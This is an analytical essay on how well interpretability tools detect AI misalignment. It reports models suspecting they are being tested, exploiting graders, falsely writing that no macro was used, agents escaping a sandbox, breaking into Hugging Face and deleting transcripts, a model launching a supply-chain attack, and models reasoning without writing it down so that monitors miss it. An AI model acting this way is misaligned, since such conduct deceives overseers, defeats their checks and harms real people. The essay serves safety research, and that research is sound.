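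Internal methods have a stronger advantage when the model doesn't write down what it suspects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6's responses to 16 evaluations. On ten of them, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested in more than 5% of responses that the model knew it was being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. The blackmail scenario was the only evaluation where the model wrote that it suspected a test in more than 5% of responses.

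If the descriptions are right, reading the transcripts would have missed most of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation might also work. They prefer their method because a model that is asked may notice clues it had missed, or may lie. Both reasons are plausible, but a direct comparison of the two methods would be stronger evidence than either.

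Anthropic has since routinely included internal measures of a model's suspicion that it is being tested in its safety tests. *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*, a summary by the software company remio of the report on Claude Mythos Preview, puts the share of transcripts with internal signs of this suspicion at about 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the same kind of representation in the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose more sharply than in any earlier model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model.

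The model's awareness of its grader matters during training too. Digital Applied (2026), a digital marketing agency that summarised the report on Claude Mythos 5, describes coding tasks where the model had a high risk of learning to exploit the grader. In about 24% of training episodes on these tasks, internal tools found that the model was aware of being graded, though it almost never wrote this down. In 6% it was exploiting the grader. The awareness reportedly changed how the model presented its work, such as making it hedge more, but not the code itself. Tests of the code would therefore have missed it.

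For Anthropic's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10 for the model's awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected this awareness to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

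In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the 43% doesn't show how the model would have behaved without the awareness. The awareness might have made the model more careful, less careful, or only more likely to add a remark. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 was cruder in some ways, but it changed the awareness and measured the result, whereas a judge who connects a readout to a choice is only interpreting the transcript. The size of the effect matters more to the developer than the number of transcripts, because a model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test poses no problem for testing.

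These measurements bear on Anthropic's case that its models are safe, because its *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the company's alignment assessment as one of several arguments that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. The report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. So far, the internal tools have given Anthropic more reason to doubt its behavioural tests but have not given it a test that could replace them.

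### Explaining what a model did

Internal tools have a better record when investigators already have a suspicious action to explain, which is a narrower task than auditing. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model told the user that the answer was 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. It might have been planning to deceive the user about the tool, or just have trusted its own calculation.

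The natural language autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to hide it. They then traced the circuits with an attribution graph and found that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's result. Both internal methods therefore supported the more innocent explanation. A behavioural test could have helped to check that explanation, for instance by giving the model a problem too hard to solve without the tool.

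In another case, internal evidence pointed towards deception. Researchers had told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, small programs that automate a task. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. Anyone who read the script carefully could see that the line was false. The descriptions of the model's activations added evidence of a motive, as they included reasoning about how to mislead whoever graded the work. This reasoning did not appear in what the model wrote.

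In June 2026, Anthropic reported the same kind of evidence about a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Interpretability tools indicated that the model knew some of its reckless actions were transgressive. This is useful to know because clearer instructions may stop a model that misunderstood the rules, but not one that understood them and broke them anyway.

### The incidents of July 2026

Investigators of the most serious incidents to date have relied mostly on evidence from outside the models. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had used. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*,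 found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report.

The transcripts were imperfect evidence because the agents had looked for ways to edit or delete them. METR found successful tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale, but could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. Activations would have been a useful check on what the agents wrote, but neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could run the main model after the incident. Investigators who have a copy of a model can usually recompute unsaved activations by running an old transcript through it. Developers who want this kind of evidence therefore need to keep their models available to investigators.

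However, nobody needed internal tools to stop the attack. OpenAI says its monitor for models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the monitor wasn't running. Switching it on would have been a simpler way to catch the agents earlier than adding a probe.

In the same month, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by tampering with software they relied on (a supply-chain attack). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations, questioned the model and read its reasoning. The model frequently used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were only simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

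Asking the model was very informative because its answers contradicted the excuse in its reasoning. It is harder to tell whether the model believed the excuse when it acted. It could have reached a different conclusion when someone asked, or it could have known all along that the excuse was false. Readouts of its activations during the attack might help distinguish these possibilities, and Anthropic's finding about reckless actions suggests that the model sometimes did know. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This rule is sensible for a developer deciding what to do next because it doesn't require knowing what the model believed.

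### Where simpler methods do as well

Some influences that a model never mentions are easy to find without examining its internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues disclosed in Claude Opus 4.6's system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Deleting the system prompt was enough to explain why, because the model then always gave an odd number. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations also referred to the reward. When the researchers edited those descriptions to refer to a penalty instead, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave more odd numbers. The internal method confirmed an explanation that comparing answers with and without the system prompt had already suggested.

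Deleting part of the prompt to find the cause of a behavior works only when investigators can guess which part to delete. For the model that answered English prompts in Russian, the cause was in the training data, and the descriptions led investigators to a hypothesis that nobody had thought of. There is no simple alternative to the tool for that task.

Sparse autoencoders have had less success as detectors. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested them as a way to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary probe makes its prediction from all the activations, whereas the team's autoencoder probe used only the strengths of a few features. With about 20 features, it did well on prompts like those in its training data but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds. The team had hoped that a few meaningful features would carry over to unfamiliar prompts better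 than thousands of raw numbers, which might include accidental patterns in the training examples. Probes trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations also did worse than the ordinary probe, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information the probe needed.

This result counts against sparse autoencoders but not against internal methods in general, because the ordinary probe that beat them also reads activations. So researchers should compare a complicated internal tool with a probe as well as with behavioural methods. A probe is usually the better choice when developers know what they want to detect and have labelled examples, while an autoencoder is more useful when they don't know what to look for.

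In the 2026 tests of individual neurons, trained classifiers also usually beat neurons as detectors, but neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours. The results from AuditBench show that a tool can help an auditor without beating the best behavioural tools. A fair test would give one auditor the neurons and another a helper model that writes varied prompts.

Internal methods have also had strong competition at changing behaviour. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. A developer who just wants a more polite model can ask for politeness in the prompt. But prompting would have been a poor substitute for internal methods in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, because telling the model that a scenario is real could itself make it suspicious.

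Probes have shown a clear practical benefit for routine monitoring, but mostly because they use little compute. Adding a probe to the language model that screened Gemini's prompts for cyberattacks reduced errors only slightly, so the language model alone could have caught most of what the probe caught, using much more compute. Nobody has comparable figures for a misaligned model in ordinary use, where the monitor would have to detect the model's own plans rather than a user's request.

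## Whether the tools will work on more capable systems, and in time

Nearly all the evidence on interpretability tools comes from current models, but the systems people worry about most have yet to be built. The tools could stop working if later models use concepts people lack, if developers move away from the transformer, or if models have reasons to hide their aims.

### Concepts that people lack

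According to Hubinger's 2019 account of his views, Olah conjectures that models become harder, then easier, then harder again to interpret as they grow more capable. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled versions instead. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like people's. Beyond that point, their concepts become increasingly alien.

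The improving part of the curve fitted Olah's experience with image classifiers, but the worsening part was a guess about systems nobody had built, and there is still little evidence for it. The network that learned modular addition used a method that no person would, but it was tiny, so a network can use an alien method without being very capable. Filan's remark about Go programs is more relevant because those programs were far stronger than any human, but the lack of discoveries inside them might only mean that few people had looked.

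The main reply is that models converge on similar representations as they improve, because they are all learning about the same world. Barez and colleagues list this among the field's core hypotheses. Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the best-known case for it in 2024, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They gave two models the same items and checked whether the models agreed about which items were most alike:

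agreement = average over items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of k items whose representations in model A are closest to that of item i, and N_B(i) is the same for model B. If the two models share 2 of every 10 neighbours, the agreement is 0.2. Among 78 image models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks agreed more with each other. Better language models also agreed more with image models. However, the highest agreement between a language model and an image model was about 0.16, well above chance but far below 1.

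Two models can also have concepts that are similar to each other's but different from people's. Chess is a better test of whether a model's concepts match ours, because DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself. McGrath and colleagues trained probes on its activations and found many concepts that human players use. Schut and colleagues later extracted concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and taught them to four grandmasters, who then solved more of the relevant puzzles. Experts could therefore learn at least a few of a superhuman system's unfamiliar concepts, but four players is a very small sample, and chess makes it unusually easy to check whether someone has learned a concept.

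More recent language models show no clear sign of the predicted decline. Tigges and colleagues described neurons in a 2026 model far more capable than the image classifiers Olah studied, and most of their descriptions predicted well when the neurons would fire. But that model isn't broadly superhuman, so it can't show what happens beyond the peak.

Some of the concepts that matter most for safety may stay familiar even in more capable systems. A model that deceives its users has to keep track of what they believe, and people already have a concept for that. But people may find it much harder to understand the purpose of the deception if it is part of a plan in a field where the model knows more than anyone. ARC's programme would avoid this difficulty because it doesn't require people to understand an explanation.

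### Tools that depend on the transformer

A change of architecture would affect some tools much more than others:

| Tool | Does it need a transformer? | Does it need concepts to be directions? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | No | Yes |
| Steering | No | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | Yes |
| Jacobian lens | No, but it needs a series of layers that ends in scores for words | Yes |
| Circuit tracing | Yes, because it replaces the MLPs and takes the attention patterns as given | Yes |
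| Natural language autoencoder | No, but it needs a copy of the model that can write text | No, except when researchers steer with an edited description |

History supports this division. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and line lengths in recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time. Researchers were already using probes before the transformer appeared in 2017, and sparse autoencoders draw on decades of earlier work in signal processing. By contrast, studies of attention patterns became common with the transformer and would be of little use without it. The survey still lists whether methods transfer beyond transformers as an open problem.

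The assumption that concepts are directions already fails in places. Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In a simplified version, the activations for day k are

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

with Monday as day 0. A probe that reads only the direction of Monday gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't tell those two apart. Adding a second direction solves the problem. A sparse autoencoder might instead learn seven separate features, which would identify the day correctly but hide the fact that the model can add days by moving around the circle. Exceptions like this are manageable as long as researchers notice them. A new architecture could make them much more common.

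Developers might adopt looped language models, which run the same layers several times before producing each token and so can do more reasoning between one written word and the next. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares how well a monitor can judge two such models from their written reasoning at different numbers of loops. Between four and eight loops, changes in how easy the models were to monitor did not correlate significantly with changes in the length of their reasoning. Length is therefore a poor guide to how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning.

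Looped models, which run the same layers several times, still have activations, so researchers could use probes and autoencoders on them. They would probably have to retrain these tools for each pass, since the same layer may compute something different each time. Researchers have rebuilt their tools for a new design before, when they moved from image classifiers to language models, but that took years.

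### What evidence from open models can show

Researchers measure how often a tool finds misalignment by trying it on models they know to be misaligned. Nearly all of these models either make no effort to hide their aims or hide them only because someone trained them to, so the results can't show how often the tool would find misalignment in a model that had its own reasons for hiding it.

Suppose a tool detects 80% of misaligned models that don't hide their aims but only 20% of those that do. It would detect 74% of all misaligned models if one in ten hid its aims, but only 26% if nine in ten did. Developers might not notice the drop, because they never learn about the models they miss. They might even see fewer alarms and conclude that their models had improved.

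Results have already failed to carry over in a small example from AuditBench, where internal tools stopped helping when the models had received harsher training against confessing. These models had no aims of their own to protect, so they are only a rough guide to models that do.

Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) applies the same reasoning to real models. Hubinger wrote that all the misaligned behaviour that had arisen by accident was easy to detect, because the models explained their motives in their written reasoning, made little effort to hide them, and misbehaved in invented scenarios. Developers had therefore practised only on the easy version of the problem. Some later cases are harder. In one, Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro, and only its activations gave evidence of a motive.

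Hubinger nevertheless expects internal methods to hold up better than behavioural ones. A more capable model can do a better job of acting aligned during a test, but "not clearly a better job of not thinking about that". This is a good reason to study internal methods, though it doesn't show that they will work, since a tool can miss a thought that the model isn't trying to hide. Training against the tool would weaken the argument further.

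### Reasoning that models no longer write down

In late 2026, several developers and testers reported that AI systems' written reasoning was becoming less informative. Developers commonly have one AI system monitor another's actions and reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

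The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For earlier models, the hardest such problems would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to do this, the test doesn't show how often they do it in ordinary use.

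A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, used 37 sets of tasks in subjects such as mathematics, puzzles and programming. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, which left too few failures to estimate its time horizon well. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate for short-answer tasks from about 150 minutes to 19. The researchers think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

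The fitted curve gives roughly

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/19)^0.55]

where t is the number of minutes the task would take a person. Astra would therefore succeed about 80% of the time on tasks of a minute and a half, and about a third of the time on tasks of an hour. So it is far from reliable at long tasks without written reasoning. A reader questioned the imaginary tasks, since the answer depends so heavily on them. The researchers replied that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles, such as sudoku, so it would be surprising if it could do tasks lasting many hours.

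The same experiments show that the text near a computation can be unrelated to it. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of competition maths problems, Astra's accuracy rose from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model more places to compute. A monitor could not use them to work out how the model reached its answer.

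Reading models' reasoning is still very useful when they write it down. In one of the tests, Astra monitored for sabotage with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. It caught 99% of cases when it could read both the reasoning and the actions, but only 54% when it could read just the actions. That difference is a rough measure of how much sabotage developers could miss if models stopped writing down the reasoning that reveals it.

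The trend is probably hard to avoid, because it seems to be a side effect of making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. Anthropic has reported a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2.

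OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was unintentional (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder. He had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report this kind of change (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). The reasoning Astra does write out may also be less useful. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI had found it "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret" (quoted in The Stack).

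All this increases the need for internal methods but doesn't improve them. Reasoning that a model doesn't write down still takes place in its activations, so these methods have something to find. But in the example of the animal that spins webs, the Jacobian lens had to reveal only one hidden step. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes probably involves dozens, and a tool could identify several of them correctly and still miss what the model was trying to do.

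### The 2025 forecast and the 2027 goal

In April 2025, Amodei bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become what he called a true "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He also set a goal for Anthropic that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both this forecast and his forecast for the finished interpretability tool were right, the systems would arrive three to nine years before the tool. He hoped that export controls on chips might give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it for interpretability. Even a two-year lead would be too short by his dates, unless the tools came early or the systems came late. He added that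 partial progress would still be useful, because each improvement in the tools helps people find more problems.

As of December 2026, it is too early to judge the 5-to-10-year forecast, since its earliest date is more than three years away. The 2027 goal looks unlikely to be met. Less than four weeks remain if "by 2027" means before the year begins, or about 13 months if it means before the year ends.

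Anthropic has made progress towards reliably detecting most problems in its models by examining their internals. Amodei predicted that such examinations would become a key part of how the company tests its most capable models, and it now uses tools for this in its safety tests before release. But using these tools doesn't show that they can reliably detect most problems. On AuditBench, the average tool of this kind added almost nothing to what could be found by chatting with the model.

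It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met the goal. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems, so nobody can say whether a tool has found most of them. Researchers can calculate a detection rate only for flaws they have planted.

AI itself has come closer to Amodei's schedule. Mills reports that when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said people could eventually see the model as the start of AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said models were becoming "superhuman" in some of their capabilities.

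### Tools for the first automated researchers

On one view, the tools need to work only on the first AI systems that can do most alignment research, which may make the deadline easier to meet. These systems would probably resemble current models more than a superintelligence would, so current tools would have a better chance of working on them. Developers would use the tools, along with other safeguards, to check that the systems weren't sabotaging the alignment research. The systems would then develop better tools for their successors.

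Hubinger calls automating the research "a very good plan" but argues that people still have to work on the hard problems themselves. Automation will be gradual, so the research may still need a lot of human work when the hard problems arrive. Developers will have to align the automated researcher before they can rely on it, which might require solving some of those problems first. People who haven't worked on the problems won't know what to ask for or how to judge the results. And if several companies are racing, the automated researcher may not have enough time to finish.

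How much this matters depends on when the hard problems arise. Hubinger expects one of them when models become smarter than the people overseeing them. At the moment, a person can read a transcript, perhaps with help from another model, and decide whether the behaviour was acceptable. Developers can then correct the model and check again. Once the work is too complex for anyone to judge, they can no longer rely on human judgement to show them what to correct. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, similarly told Transformer for *No, alignment isn't solved* that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

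Hubinger's other main concern is training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. In early 2024, he gave this a 20 to 25% chance of causing a catastrophic problem, more than any other source of misalignment he considered. A model that runs a company does better if it gains money and influence, so training would reward it for seeking them. With enough of this training, it might become an agent with consistent long-term goals. If those goals differed from its developers', it would have a reason to appear aligned until it was deployed, and training that rewarded only results would no longer correct its goals. Developers did little training of this kind when he wrote, so he thought the good behaviour of existing models was weak evidence about how models trained this way would behave.

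He had also lowered his estimate of the chance that initial training on text would by itself produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He put it at 5 to 10% in 2024 and had reduced it to 1 to 5% by 2025, because larger models had continued to behave like predictors rather than agents.

A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* thinks existing models are more reassuring evidence than Hubinger allows, because they show that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation. The commenter also expects that producing a dangerous agent would take more selection than training will ever apply. This is a fair reason to lower the estimated risk from models trained much as they are now. It is less reassuring if developers change how they train models, which is what worries Hubinger.

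Researchers can prepare for that case. Hubinger suggests training models on long tasks that might make them misaligned, and building models whose misalignment only internal tools can find, then using these models to practise detecting and fixing the problem. Because the researchers would know what was wrong with each model, they could measure how often the tools missed it. But the models would be no smarter than today's, so success would show that the tools can find well-hidden aims, but not that they can do so in a system whose work nobody understands.
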